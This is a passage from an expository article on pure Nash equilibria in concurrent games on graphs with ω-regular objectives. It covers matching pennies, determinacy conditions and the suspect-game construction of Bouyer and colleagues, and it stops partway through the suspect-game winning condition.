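# Nash equilibria in finite concurrent games with ω-regular preferences: when they exist and how to decide it

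## What are these games, and what is an equilibrium in them?

A concurrent game on a graph models several players who choose actions simultaneously in an infinite sequence of rounds. The graph has finitely many states. At each state, every player picks an action, and their combined actions determine the next state. Each player has a goal for the whole infinite run, such as having her messages keep getting through forever. Computer scientists use these games to model systems with several autonomous parts, such as networks or groups of robots, where each part has its own task and the parts are not simply opponents.

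A Nash equilibrium, the usual notion of stability in these games, consists of one strategy for each player such that no player can do better by changing hers while the others keep theirs. When players cannot randomise, some of these games have no equilibrium, so we want an algorithm that decides whether a given game has one. The definitions below come from the central work on such algorithms, *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* by Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015). *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (Bhaduri, 2025) uses nearly the same ones.

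### States, moves and strategies

Suppose two radio devices share a channel, and time runs in slots. Player 1 operates one device and player 2 the other. In each slot each player either sends or waits. A message gets through if its sender is alone on the channel; two messages at once destroy each other. Four states record the result of the latest slot: *quiet* (nobody sent), *sent1* (player 1's message got through), *sent2* (player 2's did) and *clash*. The game starts in *quiet*, and the same grid gives the next state wherever the players are:

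| | Player 2 sends | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 sends | *clash* | *sent1* |
| Player 1 waits | *sent2* | *quiet* |

A concurrent game has finite sets of states, players and actions, a rule saying which actions each player has available at each state, and a transition table. A move consists of one available action for every player, and the table gives the next state for each state and move. The channel game has four states with four moves each, so its table has sixteen entries. A game is turn-based if at each state at most one player has more than one action available. Chess is turn-based, but the channel game is not. Bouyer and colleagues use a slightly richer shared-channel example, whose states record how much energy each device has left and how many of its messages have got through.

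A play is an infinite sequence of states in which some move leads from each state to the next, and a history is a finite beginning of a play. A pure strategy assigns to every history one of the actions the player then has available. A profile consists of one strategy per player. Since nothing is random, a profile produces exactly one play from a given start state, called its outcome. If player 1 sends in odd slots and waits in even ones, while player 2 does the reverse, the outcome is *quiet*, *sent1*, *sent2*, *sent1*, *sent2* and so on. A play that consists of a finite path followed by a cycle that repeats forever, like this one, is called a lasso.

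Strategies here depend on the states visited, not on the actions that led there. With two devices this makes no difference, because on this channel the players can infer the move from the state. Suppose there is a third device, and *clash* means that two or more players sent. If player 1 should send and the others should wait under the profile, but the next state is *clash*, player 1 can tell that somebody departed from the profile, but not whether it was player 2 or player 3. Bouyer and colleagues consider this realistic for distributed systems, where the players see only the effects of actions, and their method keeps a list of suspects.

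### What counts as winning

A player's objective is the set of plays that count as wins for that player. The standard objectives depend only on which states a play visits, or on which states it visits infinitely often. In the table, $T$ is a set of states, and $Q_i$ and $R_i$ are paired sets of states. Each state has a number, called its priority, in a parity objective and a colour in a Muller objective.

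| Objective | The player wins if the play | Example on the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | visits $T$ at least once | player 1 gets a message through at some point |
| Safety | never visits $T$ | no clash ever happens |
| Büchi | visits $T$ infinitely often | player 1 gets messages through again and again |
| Co-Büchi | visits $T$ only finitely often | from some slot on there are no more clashes |
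| Parity | has an even number as the smallest priority it shows infinitely often | priority 1 for *clash*, 2 for *sent1*, 3 for the rest: clashes stop and player 1 keeps getting through |
| Rabin | for at least one $i$, visits $Q_i$ infinitely often and $R_i$ only finitely often | player 1 keeps getting through and clashes stop, or quiet slots recur and player 2 stops getting through |
| Streett | for every $i$, visits $R_i$ infinitely often if it visits $Q_i$ infinitely often | if clashes recur, so do quiet slots; if player 2 keeps getting through, so does player 1 |
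| Muller | shows infinitely often a set of colours that is on a given list | the recurring states are exactly *sent1* and *sent2*, or exactly *quiet* |

For the same $T$, a play satisfies the safety objective exactly when it fails the reachability objective. The same holds for co-Büchi and Büchi, and for Streett and Rabin with the same pairs. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) describes a Streett pair as a request and a response, where every request that recurs forever must get a response that recurs forever. Parity objectives include Büchi (priority 0 on $T$, 1 elsewhere) and co-Büchi (priority 1 on $T$, 2 elsewhere). The textbook's parity condition uses the largest recurring priority instead of the smallest, but the two conventions are equivalent, since subtracting every priority from a large enough even number turns either into the other.

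All eight goals in the table are ω-regular. The letter ω stands for the infinite length of the sequences, and a set of infinite sequences is ω-regular if a finite automaton can recognise it. Such an automaton has finitely many internal states, reads the play one state at a time, for ever, and accepts or rejects according to which internal states recur. Other ω-regular goals, such as "every clash is followed at once by a quiet slot", depend on the order of states, which the set of visited states does not reveal. But a small automaton can remember whether the last slot was a clash and whether the rule has already failed. The game and the automaton can then be combined into a larger game, their product, whose states each pair a state of the original game with a state of the automaton. In the product, the goal becomes a condition on recurring states. A deterministic parity automaton can recognise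 any ω-regular set, so *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) describes parity objectives as a canonical representation of all ω-regular ones. If each of $n$ players has a goal that needs an automaton with $k$ states, the game graph can grow by a factor of $k^n$.

Bouyer and colleagues therefore also treat objectives given directly as deterministic Büchi or Rabin automata, without first building the product. They add circuit objectives, each defined by a Boolean circuit with one input for each state. An input is true if the play visits that state infinitely often, and the player wins if the circuit outputs true.

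A player with a single objective has a very coarse preference relation. If $\Omega_A$ is the objective of player $A$, she finds the play $\rho'$ at least as good as $\rho$, written $\rho \lesssim_A \rho'$, exactly when $\rho' \in \Omega_A$ or $\rho \notin \Omega_A$. So she prefers every play she wins to every play she loses, and is indifferent among the plays she wins and among the plays she loses. We can represent this with a payoff of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An operator who weighs bandwidth against battery life needs finer preferences, which come up later.

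### Equilibria on the channel, and three questions about them

Let $\sigma$ be a profile and $s$ a start state, and write $\mathrm{Out}(s,\sigma)$ for the outcome. For a player $A$ and another strategy $\sigma'$ of hers, let $\sigma[A \mapsto \sigma']$ be the profile in which she plays $\sigma'$ and everyone else plays as before. Then $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium from $s$ if

$$\mathrm{Out}(s,\sigma[A \mapsto \sigma']) \lesssim_A \mathrm{Out}(s,\sigma)$$

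for every player $A$ and every strategy $\sigma'$ of $A$. With win-or-lose preferences a winner has nothing to gain, so the condition only concerns the losing set $L$, the players who lose along the outcome. None of them may be able to turn her loss into a win on her own.

Suppose each player on the channel has the Büchi objective of getting through infinitely often. The profile in which they take turns is an equilibrium because both win. The profile in which both send in every slot, whatever happens, is also an equilibrium, even though the play stays in *clash* forever and both lose. A player who stopped sending would still never get through, because her opponent occupies every slot. In a third equilibrium, player 1 always sends and player 2 always waits. Player 2 loses, but sending would bring her only clashes. The profile in which both always wait is not an equilibrium, because either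 player could start sending and win.

So a game can have both good and bad equilibria, and we may want to know more than whether one exists. Bouyer and colleagues study three decision problems, each with a game and a start state as input.

- The value problem: can a given player guarantee a given result, whatever the others do? With a single objective this comes down to whether she can force a win.
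- The existence problem: is there a Nash equilibrium?
- The constrained existence problem: is there a Nash equilibrium in which every player's result lies between a given lower and a given upper bound?

On the channel, player 1 can guarantee that no clash ever happens by never sending, but she cannot guarantee that a message gets through, since player 2 may always send. For the constrained problem, Bhaduri writes the bounds as payoffs, so for each player they can require a win (both bounds 1), require a loss (both 0) or leave the result open (0 and 1). In the Büchi version above, the answer for "player 1 wins and player 2 loses" is yes. Bouyer and colleagues use plays as bounds, which also works for finer preferences. For every objective in the table, it is enough to record which states such a play visits and which it visits infinitely often.

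### Two players with opposite goals

Most algorithms for equilibria end up solving a much simpler kind of game, a turn-based game with two players and exactly one winner. The players are usually called Eve and Adam. Each position belongs to one player, who chooses which edge to follow from it. Eve wins the plays that satisfy a given condition and Adam wins all the others, so the game is zero-sum. A strategy for Eve is winning from a position if she wins every play that starts there and follows the strategy. Her winning region is the set of positions from which she has a winning strategy, and Adam's is defined similarly.

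The two regions cannot overlap. If both players had winning strategies from the same position, the play that results from using both would satisfy the winning condition and violate it. A game is determined if the two regions together cover every position. By the Borel determinacy theorem, turn-based games in which the players see everything are determined whenever the winning condition is a Borel set, a very broad class that includes all the objectives above. This guarantee fails when players choose simultaneously. Bertrand and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where neither player has a winning strategy. The two-action version, matching pennies, is the usual source of games without equilibria.

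The value problem can be treated as a turn-based game between Eve, who is the player, and Adam, the coalition of all her opponents. Letting Adam see Eve's action before he chooses his doesn't change whether she can guarantee a win with a pure strategy, since such a strategy has to work against every reply.

For reachability conditions, one can compute the winning regions by working backwards from the target $T$. For a set of positions $U$, let $\mathrm{Pre}(U)$ contain Eve's positions with at least one edge into $U$ and Adam's positions whose edges all lead into $U$. The computation starts with $X_0 = T$ and repeats $X_{i+1} = X_i \cup \mathrm{Pre}(X_i)$ until it adds no new positions. The result is the attractor of $T$, the set of positions from which Eve can force a visit to $T$.

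Here is a game with four positions. Eve owns $a$, from which she can go to the target $t$ or to $c$. Adam owns $b$ and $c$. From $b$ he can go to $a$ or $t$, and from $c$ he can go to $b$ or stay at $c$. The only edge from $t$ leads back to $t$.

- $X_0 = \{t\}$.
- $X_1 = \{t, a\}$, because Eve can step from $a$ to $t$. Position $b$ has to wait, since Adam could still go to $a$, which was not yet in the set.
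- $X_2 = \{t, a, b\}$, because both edges from $b$ now lead into the set.
- $X_3 = X_2$. Adam can stay at $c$ for ever, so $c$ never comes in.

Eve wins from $t$, $a$ and $b$ by always moving to a position that joined the attractor earlier than her current one. Adam wins from $c$. The same reasoning works in any finite reachability game. Outside the attractor, Eve has no edge into it and Adam always has an edge that stays out, so he can avoid the target forever. This proves determinacy for these games without the general theorem. *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) gives a running time for computing the attractor that is proportional to the number of edges.

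### What "hard" means, and how large the input is

Later sections place each problem in a complexity class, which bounds the time or memory an algorithm needs as the input grows.

- P: an algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in the length of the input, as with reachability games.
- NP: every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- coNP: every "no" has such a proof.
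- $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}_{\parallel}$: a polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem if it may submit one batch of NP questions, all of them written before any answer comes back.
- PSPACE: polynomial memory is enough, however long the computation takes.
- EXPTIME: the time is at most exponential in a polynomial of the input length.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), illustrates NP with the search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A list of names is easy to check, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying all groups. Whether P equals NP is still open. Deciding who wins a two-player Streett game is coNP-complete, as *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei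 Games with Universal Trees* (2026) recalls, and for Muller games with colours the problem is PSPACE-complete. Parity games lie in both NP and coNP, because the winner always has a winning strategy that depends only on the current position, and such a strategy is a short proof that one can check quickly.

All these bounds are relative to the length of the input, and here the input includes the transition table, written out in full. If $\mathrm{Mov}(s,A)$ is the set of actions of player $A$ at state $s$, the table takes

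$$\sum_{s} \prod_{A} |\mathrm{Mov}(s,A)| \cdot \lceil \log |\mathrm{States}| \rceil$$

bits. The product runs over the players, so the table can be exponential in their number. For two devices it takes 32 bits. With 30 devices on the same kind of channel there are 32 states (*quiet*, *clash* and one success state per device) and $2^{30}$ moves at each, which makes about 34 billion entries. An algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the table may thus be exponential in the number of players. Turn-based games escape this, because all but one of the factors in each product are 1.

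One could describe the table more briefly, for instance with formulas. Bouyer and colleagues point out that this makes the problems formally harder, because the same game becomes a shorter input. They keep the explicit table so that they can compare their results with earlier ones. No encoding is short for every game, because there are so many different transition tables for a given number of states, actions and players that any encoding needs as many bits as the full table for at least one of them.

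## Why can an equilibrium fail to exist?

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. Player 1 wins if the coins show the same side, and player 2 wins if they differ. As a concurrent game it has three states: *start*, *same* and *different*. At *start* each player chooses heads or tails. Equal choices lead to *same* and unequal ones to *different*, and the play then stays there for ever. Player 1 has the reachability objective with target *same*, and player 2 the one with target *different*. There are four moves at *start*:

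| Player 1 | Player 2 | Next state | Loser | How the loser could have won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | *same* | player 2 | by choosing tails |
| heads | tails | *different* | player 1 | by choosing tails |
| tails | heads | *different* | player 1 | by choosing heads |
| tails | tails | *same* | player 2 | by choosing heads |

Neither player has a choice after the first round, so a pure strategy is just a choice of heads or tails, and the four rows cover all the profiles. In every row, the loser would win by turning over her own coin, so no profile is an equilibrium.

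The result does not depend on reachability. Player 1 would win exactly the same plays if her objective were never to visit *different* (a safety objective) or to visit *same* infinitely often (a Büchi objective). Bouyer and colleagues add a round of matching pennies before other games to show how hard it is to decide whether an equilibrium exists.

One might hope that more rounds would help, since the players could then react to the past. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, discuss a version in which equal coins lead back to *start* and unequal coins lead to *different*. Player 2 wins if the play ever reaches *different*, and player 1 wins if it never does. Both may now have to choose infinitely often, with as much memory as they like. But as long as the play is still at *start*, the history is just *start* repeated some number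 of times, so a pure strategy is a fixed list of heads and tails. If the play reaches *different*, player 1 could have copied player 2's list and stayed at *start* for ever. If it never does, player 2 could have shown the opposite of player 1's first coin. Either way the loser had a better strategy. Memory makes a pure strategy more complicated, but no less predictable, and an equilibrium has to withstand a deviation tailored to it. (Tossing the coin would make it unpredictable, but that is not a pure strategy.)

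Both examples are instances of a general rule for two-player games with exactly one winner. Such a game has an equilibrium if and only if one of the players has a winning strategy, as Le Roux (2012) remarks in *From winning strategy to Nash equilibrium*. If player 1 wins in an equilibrium, player 2 cannot win by changing her strategy, so player 1's strategy is winning. Conversely, a winning strategy together with any strategy of the opponent is an equilibrium. So these games have no equilibrium exactly when they are not determined.

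### Turn-based games always have one

If player 1 has to show her coin first, an equilibrium exists. Player 2 sees the coin, shows the other side and wins, whichever side player 1 chose. More generally, every turn-based game in which each player has a single ω-regular objective has a pure Nash equilibrium, regardless of the number of players or how their goals overlap.

To prove this, we say that a player *can force a win after* a history $h$ if she has a strategy for the rest of the game that makes her win whatever the others do. Whether she wins depends on the whole play, including $h$, since she may, for instance, have already visited her target during $h$.

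We first choose a play $\rho$ for the players to follow. Each player chooses arbitrarily until she can force a win, and from then on she follows a strategy that forces one. These strategies do not conflict, because only one player chooses at each state, and if two players can both force a win, both will win. So a player who loses $\rho$ could not have forced a win at any point along it.

Next we have to stop the losers from deviating. Suppose $B$ loses $\rho$, and after some history $h$ on $\rho$ it is her turn and she goes to a state $s'$ other than the intended one. She cannot force a win after $hs'$ either, since otherwise she could have forced a win after $h$ by going to $s'$.

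The rest of the game is a turn-based game between $B$, who tries to achieve its objective, and the coalition of all other players, who try to prevent this. Since $B$ has no winning strategy, the coalition has one by determinacy. In the profile, the others switch to this strategy as soon as they see $s'$, so $B$ still loses after deviating. The winners have no reason to deviate either, so the profile is an equilibrium.

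The others also have to know whom to punish, since a strategy that stops $B$ may let another loser win. In a turn-based game they can identify the deviator from the visited states alone, because only the player whose turn it was can have taken the play off $\rho$.

A small example has three players and five states. At $a$, player 1 can go to $m$ or $d$. At $d$, player 3 can go to $e$ or $n$. The states $m$, $e$ and $n$ lead only to themselves. Only player 2 wins at $m$, players 1 and 3 win at $e$, and nobody wins at $n$. Nobody can force a win from $a$, because player 1 would need player 3's help, and players 2 and 3 would both need player 1's. So player 1 may choose either move, and we let her go to $m$. She loses there, but if she goes to $d$ instead, player 3 goes to $n$ and she still loses. Player 3 also loses at $m$, but cannot change this because he never gets a turn.

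This equilibrium is a little odd because player 3 threatens to give up her own win at $e$. The definition permits this because the play never reaches $d$, so the threat does not affect her outcome. *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, 2026) contrasts such non-credible threats with subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the strategies must form an equilibrium after every history. In the example, this requirement makes player 1 move to $d$ and player 3 move to $e$. Subgame-perfect equilibria in pure, finite-memory strategies also exist in all turn-based games with ω-regular objectives.

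Memory matters here, unlike in matching pennies, because the players may have to remember who deviated. For parity objectives they need to remember little else, since winning strategies in parity games depend only on the current state. *Multiplayer Cost Games with Simple Nash Equilibria* (2012) gives equilibria for these objectives whose memory is at most linear. Without memory, there may be no single profile that is an equilibrium from every starting state. In an example by Alluwaym and colleagues, six players in a circle pass a token to a neighbour at each turn. Every second player wants the token to leave her neighbourhood, which is her own place and the two next to it. The other three want it never to leave theirs. If each player must always pass to the same neighbour, no profile is an equilibrium from all six starting places.

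The existence theorem is usually credited to Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdzinski. Their paper *On Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (2004) proves it for ω-regular objectives, even when chance decides some of the transitions. *A Note on the Nash Equilibria of Some Multi-Player Reachability / Safety Games* (Kehagias, 2018) cites a corollary in their work for the deterministic case with arbitrary Borel objectives. But according to *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (2019), Mertens and Neyman had already used Borel determinacy to find approximate equilibria in turn-based games with Borel payoffs, and these become exact when the payoffs take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1.

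So the existence problem is trivial for turn-based games, where only the constrained version needs an algorithm, but both problems are nontrivial for concurrent games.

### What goes wrong when players move at once

The same proof fails for matching pennies. Neither player can force a win from *start*, so both choose arbitrarily. Suppose both choose heads, so that player 2 loses. In a turn-based game, it would follow that she cannot force a win after deviating either. But here she can switch to tails and reach *different*, where she has already won. She could not have forced this from *start*, because it also depends on player 1 choosing heads.

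Player 1 has no strategy that stops player 2 from winning, because whichever side of the coin player 1 chooses, player 2 can choose a side that beats it. Player 2 has no winning strategy at *start* either, so the game is not determined.

With three or more players, the proof can also fail because the other players may not know who deviated, and so whom to punish. Suppose that at a state *ask*, players 1 and 2 simultaneously answer yes or no. If both answer yes, the play goes to *agree*, where only player 3 wins. Otherwise it goes to *broken*, where player 3 chooses between *one*, a state where only player 1 wins, and *two*, where only player 2 wins. The play that ends in *agree* cannot be the outcome of an equilibrium. To deter player 1 from answering no, player 3 must plan to go from *broken* to *two*, but to deter player 2, she must plan to go to *one*. She sees the same history in both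 cases, *ask* and then *broken*, so her strategy has to make the same choice, and either player 1 or player 2 gains by answering no.

This game has no equilibrium because player 3 cannot see the actions, not because determinacy fails. Players 2 and 3 together can stop player 1 using pure strategies, and players 1 and 3 can stop player 2 in the same way. If player 3 could see the actions, she would punish whichever player deviated, and *agree* would be an equilibrium outcome.

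This small game does have other equilibria, such as one where player 1 answers no and player 3 goes to *one*. But we can remove them by adding a fourth player and a first round in which players 3 and 4 play matching pennies. The game moves to *ask* if the coins match, and otherwise ends in a state where only player 3 wins. Player 4 wins in every other outcome. If the coins differ, player 4 gains by turning hers over. If they match and the play ends in *one* or *two*, player 3 gains by turning hers over. The only remaining outcome is *agree*, where player 1 or player 2 gains by answering no. So the larger game has no equilibrium, although it would have one if the players saw each other's actions.

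### When simultaneous choices do no harm

With only two players, a player who sees an unexpected state and has not deviated herself knows that the other player did. Determinacy is then enough to guarantee an equilibrium. Let the players have objectives $\Omega_1$ and $\Omega_2$, which may overlap. Consider the game in which player 1 tries to achieve $\Omega_1$ and player 2 tries to stop her, and the one in which player 2 tries to achieve $\Omega_2$ and player 1 tries to stop her. Assume that both games are determined.

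- If one of the players has a winning strategy for her own objective, she uses it. The other player picks a reply that makes her win too, if there is one, and any reply otherwise. Neither can improve.
- If neither has one, then by determinacy each has a strategy that makes the other lose. If both use these strategies, both lose, and neither can do anything about it.

Le Roux's equilibrium-transfer theorem extends this to finer preferences. Suppose that in a two-player game, for every set of outcomes, either player 1 can force the outcome into the set or player 2 can keep it out. Then the game has a pure equilibrium for all preferences of finite height, meaning that a player's result can strictly improve only a bounded number of times in a row. Some such restriction is necessary, since a single player whose possible results improve without end has no best strategy. For finite tables, *Polynomial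 algorithms computing two lexicographically safe Nash equilibria in finite two-person games* (2021) recalls an older theorem that a table has an equilibrium for all preferences exactly when every win-or-lose game on it is determined.

The theorem holds for any kind of two-player game, whether or not it is played on a graph. Le Roux writes that it seems to fail for three players, although he had no clear-cut general counterexample. For turn-based games the number of players does not matter, and *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games* (2014) allows countably many.

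Bordais and colleagues give a condition for a concurrent game to be determined that one can check state by state. The local interaction at a state is the table of next states, with a row for each action of player 1 and a column for each action of player 2. They call the table determined if, for every set $V$ of next states, some row lies entirely inside $V$ or some column lies entirely outside it. In other words, if the game lasted one round and player 1 wanted to reach $V$, one of the players would have a winning action.

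Two of their examples, with next states $x$, $y$ and $z$, look almost the same:

$$
I=\begin{pmatrix} x & x & z\\ x & y & y\\ z & y & z\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
J=\begin{pmatrix} x & x & z\\ x & z & y\\ z & y & y\end{pmatrix}
$$

The table $I$ is determined. Each of the three states is missing from one row and from one column. So if $V$ contains one state, player 2 can choose the column without it, and if $V$ contains two, player 1 can choose the row without the third. The cases where $V$ is empty or contains all three states are trivial. Swapping the middle entry of $I$ with the bottom right one gives $J$, which is not determined. If $V=\{z\}$, no row consists of $z$ alone, and every column contains a $z$. Matching pennies is not determined for the same reason, with $V=\{\textit{same}\}$.

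Bordais and colleagues prove that if every local interaction in a two-player concurrent game is determined, then the whole game is determined for every Borel objective. The proof compares the game with its sequential version, in which player 1 chooses first at every state and player 2 sees her action before replying. The sequential version is turn-based and therefore determined. Any winning strategy for player 1 in this version also wins in the concurrent game, as in the value problem.

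The harder case is when player 2 wins the sequential version, because her replies may depend on an action she can no longer see. Suppose the local interaction is $I$ and her strategy's replies to the three rows lead to $x$, $x$ and $y$. Let $R=\{x,y\}$. Player 1 has no row that avoids $R$, because player 2 has a reply in $R$ to each of them. Since $I$ is determined, player 2 must then have a column that lies entirely in $R$, and the middle column is one. She can choose it without seeing player 1's action. Whichever state comes next, her sequential strategy also leads there in reply to some row, so she continues as if player 1 had chosen that row. The play she imagines visits the same states as the real one and follows her winning strategy, so she wins.

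Together with the two-case argument above, this gives a pure equilibrium in every two-player concurrent game with determined local interactions and win-or-lose Borel objectives. Bordais and colleagues remark that the result extends to finer preferences, but they don't write out a proof. They also show that the result covers more than games that can be rewritten as turn-based ones, because some determined tables do not arise from any game in which the players take turns, even if we ignore duplicate rows and columns.

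The condition is also the weakest possible of its kind. For every table that is not determined, and every Borel objective that some plays satisfy and others do not, there is a game in which that table is the only undetermined one and neither player has a winning strategy. A game with undetermined tables can still have an equilibrium. The radio channel has an undetermined table at every state, because with $V=\{\textit{clash},\textit{quiet}\}$, two devices that send or wait are playing matching pennies. It still has several equilibria when each player just wants to get through infinitely often, because those goals are compatible.

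The condition has a natural counterpart for more players: for every coalition and every set of results, either the coalition can force the result into the set or the remaining players can keep it out. *A three-person deterministic graphical game without Nash equilibria* (2016) shows that this condition is no longer sufficient, by giving a table for three players with two actions each that satisfies it but has no equilibrium for some preferences. The condition is not necessary either.

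### Equilibria in which everyone loses

Having no equilibrium is different from having only bad ones. Let us add a third action to the one-round version of matching pennies: either player may withdraw, and if at least one of them does, the play goes to a state *off*, where it stays and both lose. The table at *start* is now

| | Heads | Tails | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | *same* | *different* | *off* |
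| Tails | *different* | *same* | *off* |
| Withdraw | *off* | *off* | *off* |

This is another of the determined tables of Bordais and colleagues. If $V$ contains *off*, player 1 can force the play into $V$ by withdrawing, and if it does not, player 2 can keep the play out of $V$ by withdrawing. So there must be an equilibrium. If both players choose a side of the coin, the loser could have won by choosing the other side. If exactly one player withdraws, she could have won by choosing the right side. The only equilibrium is for both to withdraw, since neither can then change the result on her own, and in it both players lose.

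The players would not find the equilibrium by trial and error. If they start from any other pair of actions, and one player at a time switches only when doing so turns a loss into a win, they end up turning over their coins forever.

An algorithm for the existence problem must answer "yes" for this game and "no" for ordinary matching pennies. If we ask for an equilibrium in which player 1 wins, the answer is "no" for both. Any profile that produces a play everyone wins is an equilibrium, so a game whose only equilibria are all-lose has no such play.

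## How does the suspect game work?

Since the players see only the visited states, they may know that somebody deviated but not who, and then they need a single response that works against everyone who might have done it. In the suspect game of Bouyer and colleagues, each position consists of the current state and a list of these suspects. Two players, Eve and Adam, take turns: Eve proposes a move for every player in the original game, and Adam looks for a deviation that benefits one of them. Equilibria of the original game correspond to winning strategies for Eve, so algorithms for two-player turn-based games can be used to search for them.

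### Who could have done it?

On the radio channel with three devices, suppose again that player 1 should send and the others should wait. From the next state, the players can draw these conclusions:

| Next state | How one player could have caused it | Suspects |
|---|---|---|
| *sent1* | by doing what the profile prescribes | 1, 2 and 3 |
| *quiet* | player 1 by waiting | 1 |
| *clash* | player 2 or player 3 by sending | 2 and 3 |
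| *sent2* or *sent3* | no one could, since two players would have to change their actions | nobody |

In general, let $m$ be the proposed move at a state $s$, and let $m[A \mapsto a]$ be the same move with player $A$'s action replaced by $a$. The suspects for the transition from $s$ to $s'$ are the players who could have caused it by changing at most their own action:

$$\mathrm{Susp}((s,s'),m)=\{A \mid \mathrm{Tab}(s,m[A\mapsto a])=s' \text{ for some } a\in\mathrm{Mov}(s,A)\}.$$

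Here $\mathrm{Tab}$ is the transition table. If $m$ leads to $s'$, every player is a suspect, because $a$ may be the action the player was supposed to choose anyway. So a suspect is any player whom the visited states do not rule out as the deviator, and she may not have deviated yet.

A Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player, though she may deviate as often as she likes. The deviator must therefore be a suspect at every transition. For a path $\rho=s_0s_1s_2\dots$ and a profile $\sigma$, write $\sigma(h)$ for the move that $\sigma$ prescribes after the history $h$. The suspects for the whole path are

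$$\mathrm{Susp}(\rho,\sigma)=\bigcap_{k}\mathrm{Susp}\big((s_k,s_{k+1}),\sigma(s_0\dots s_k)\big).$$

Suppose that the slot in the table ends in *clash*, which leaves players 2 and 3 as suspects. In the following slot, the profile tells player 2 to send and the others to wait, but there is another clash. Only player 1 or player 3 could have caused it, so player 3 is the only remaining suspect.

The suspects for an infinite path are exactly the players who could have produced it on their own:

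$$A\in\mathrm{Susp}(\rho,\sigma)\quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathrm{Out}(s_0,\sigma[A\mapsto\sigma'])=\rho\ \text{ for some strategy } \sigma' \text{ of } A.$$

Suppose $A$ is a suspect at every transition. Then for each $k$ she has an action $a_k$ that takes the play from $s_k$ to $s_{k+1}$ while the others follow $\sigma$. Let $\sigma'$ choose $a_k$ after the history $s_0\dots s_k$, and any available action after all other histories. This strategy is well defined because the histories $s_0\dots s_k$ all have different lengths, and it produces $\rho$ when the others follow $\sigma$. Conversely, if $A$ can produce $\rho$ with some strategy, the actions she chooses along $\rho$ make her a suspect at every transition.

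### Trigger profiles

An equilibrium combines an outcome with threats that stop the players from leaving it. To study the threats separately, Bouyer and colleagues use trigger profiles. A profile $\sigma$ is a trigger profile for a play $\pi$ from $s$ if

$$\mathrm{Out}(s,\sigma[A\mapsto\sigma'])\lesssim_A\pi$$

for every player $A$ and every strategy $\sigma'$ of $A$. In other words, if the others follow $\sigma$, no player can achieve anything better than $\pi$, whatever she does.

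When $\pi$ is the profile's own outcome, this is exactly the definition of a Nash equilibrium. A profile can also be a trigger profile for other plays. For instance, the equilibrium on the two-device channel in which both players always send is a trigger profile for every play, including the one in which they take turns, because neither player can ever get through by changing her strategy.

### The rules

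Fix a concurrent game $\mathcal{G}$, a start state $s_0$ and a play $\pi$ from $s_0$, which is the candidate outcome. The suspect game $\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{G},\pi)$ starts at the position $(s_0,\mathrm{Agt})$, where $\mathrm{Agt}$ is the set of all players. At a position $(s,P)$, the play of $\mathcal{G}$ has reached the state $s$ and $P$ is the set of remaining suspects. Each round has the following steps:

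1. At $(s,P)$, Eve proposes a move $m$ that is available at $s$. The position becomes $(s,P,m)$, and it is Adam's turn.
2. Adam picks the next state $s'$.
3. The position becomes $(s',\,P\cap\mathrm{Susp}((s,s'),m))$, and it is Eve's turn again.

Adam obeys if he picks the state to which $m$ leads, and in that case $P$ stays the same. If he picks another state, only the players who could have caused that transition remain in $P$. He may pick a state that no single player could have caused, but then $P$ becomes empty and stays empty. In Bhaduri's description, Adam picks the move that the players actually make instead of the next state, but the new position depends only on the state to which that move leads.

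The set of suspects never grows, so it can change at most as many times as there are players. Every play $\eta$ of the suspect game therefore has a final set of suspects, written $\lambda(\eta)$. Let $\mathrm{proj}(\eta)$ be the sequence of states of $\mathcal{G}$ that $\eta$ goes through. Eve wins $\eta$ if

$$\mathrm{proj}(\eta)\lesssim_A\pi\quad\text{for every } A\in\lambda(\eta),$$

and otherwise Adam wins. So Adam has to find a play that some remaining suspect prefers to the candidate. If no suspects remain, Eve wins automatically. Two or more players must then have deviated together, and a Nash equilibrium does not have to prevent that.

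Adam sees the whole move Eve proposes before he picks the next state. This is fair because an equilibrium has to withstand even deviations tailored to it, as in matching pennies. Adam never has to say who deviated. He wins if any remaining suspect gains, so Eve's proposals have to work against all remaining suspects at once.

Sometimes this is impossible, as in the earlier game where players 1 and 2 answer yes or no at *ask* and the candidate is the play that ends in *agree*. If Adam goes to *broken*, players 1 and 2 are both suspects, and one of them wins whichever way Eve sends player 3.

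On the channel with three devices, one punishment can work against two suspects. Suppose every player wants to get through infinitely often, and in the candidate play player 1 always sends and the others always wait. If Adam answers with a clash, players 2 and 3 are the suspects. Eve then proposes that all three send in every slot. No player can end the clashes alone, so both suspects lose.

In a turn-based game, at most one suspect is left after Adam first disobeys. From then on, the suspect game is the same as the game used to prove that turn-based games always have equilibria, in which one player plays against a coalition of all the others.

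The suspect game is turn-based, even though $\mathcal{G}$ is concurrent. For all the preferences considered so far, this makes it determined, meaning that either Eve or Adam has a winning strategy from every position. This holds even when $\mathcal{G}$ is matching pennies, where neither of the original players has a winning strategy. The suspect game can also be defined for infinite $\mathcal{G}$ and arbitrary preferences.

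### Only the losers matter

The suspect games for different candidates have the same positions and edges, and only Eve's winning condition depends on $\pi$. If each player has a single objective, this condition depends on very little about $\pi$.

Take a player $A$ among the final suspects. If she wins $\pi$, then no play is better for her, so $\mathrm{proj}(\eta)\lesssim_A\pi$ always holds. If she loses $\pi$, it holds exactly when she loses $\mathrm{proj}(\eta)$ too. Let $L$ be the losing set of $\pi$. Eve wins $\eta$ if and only if

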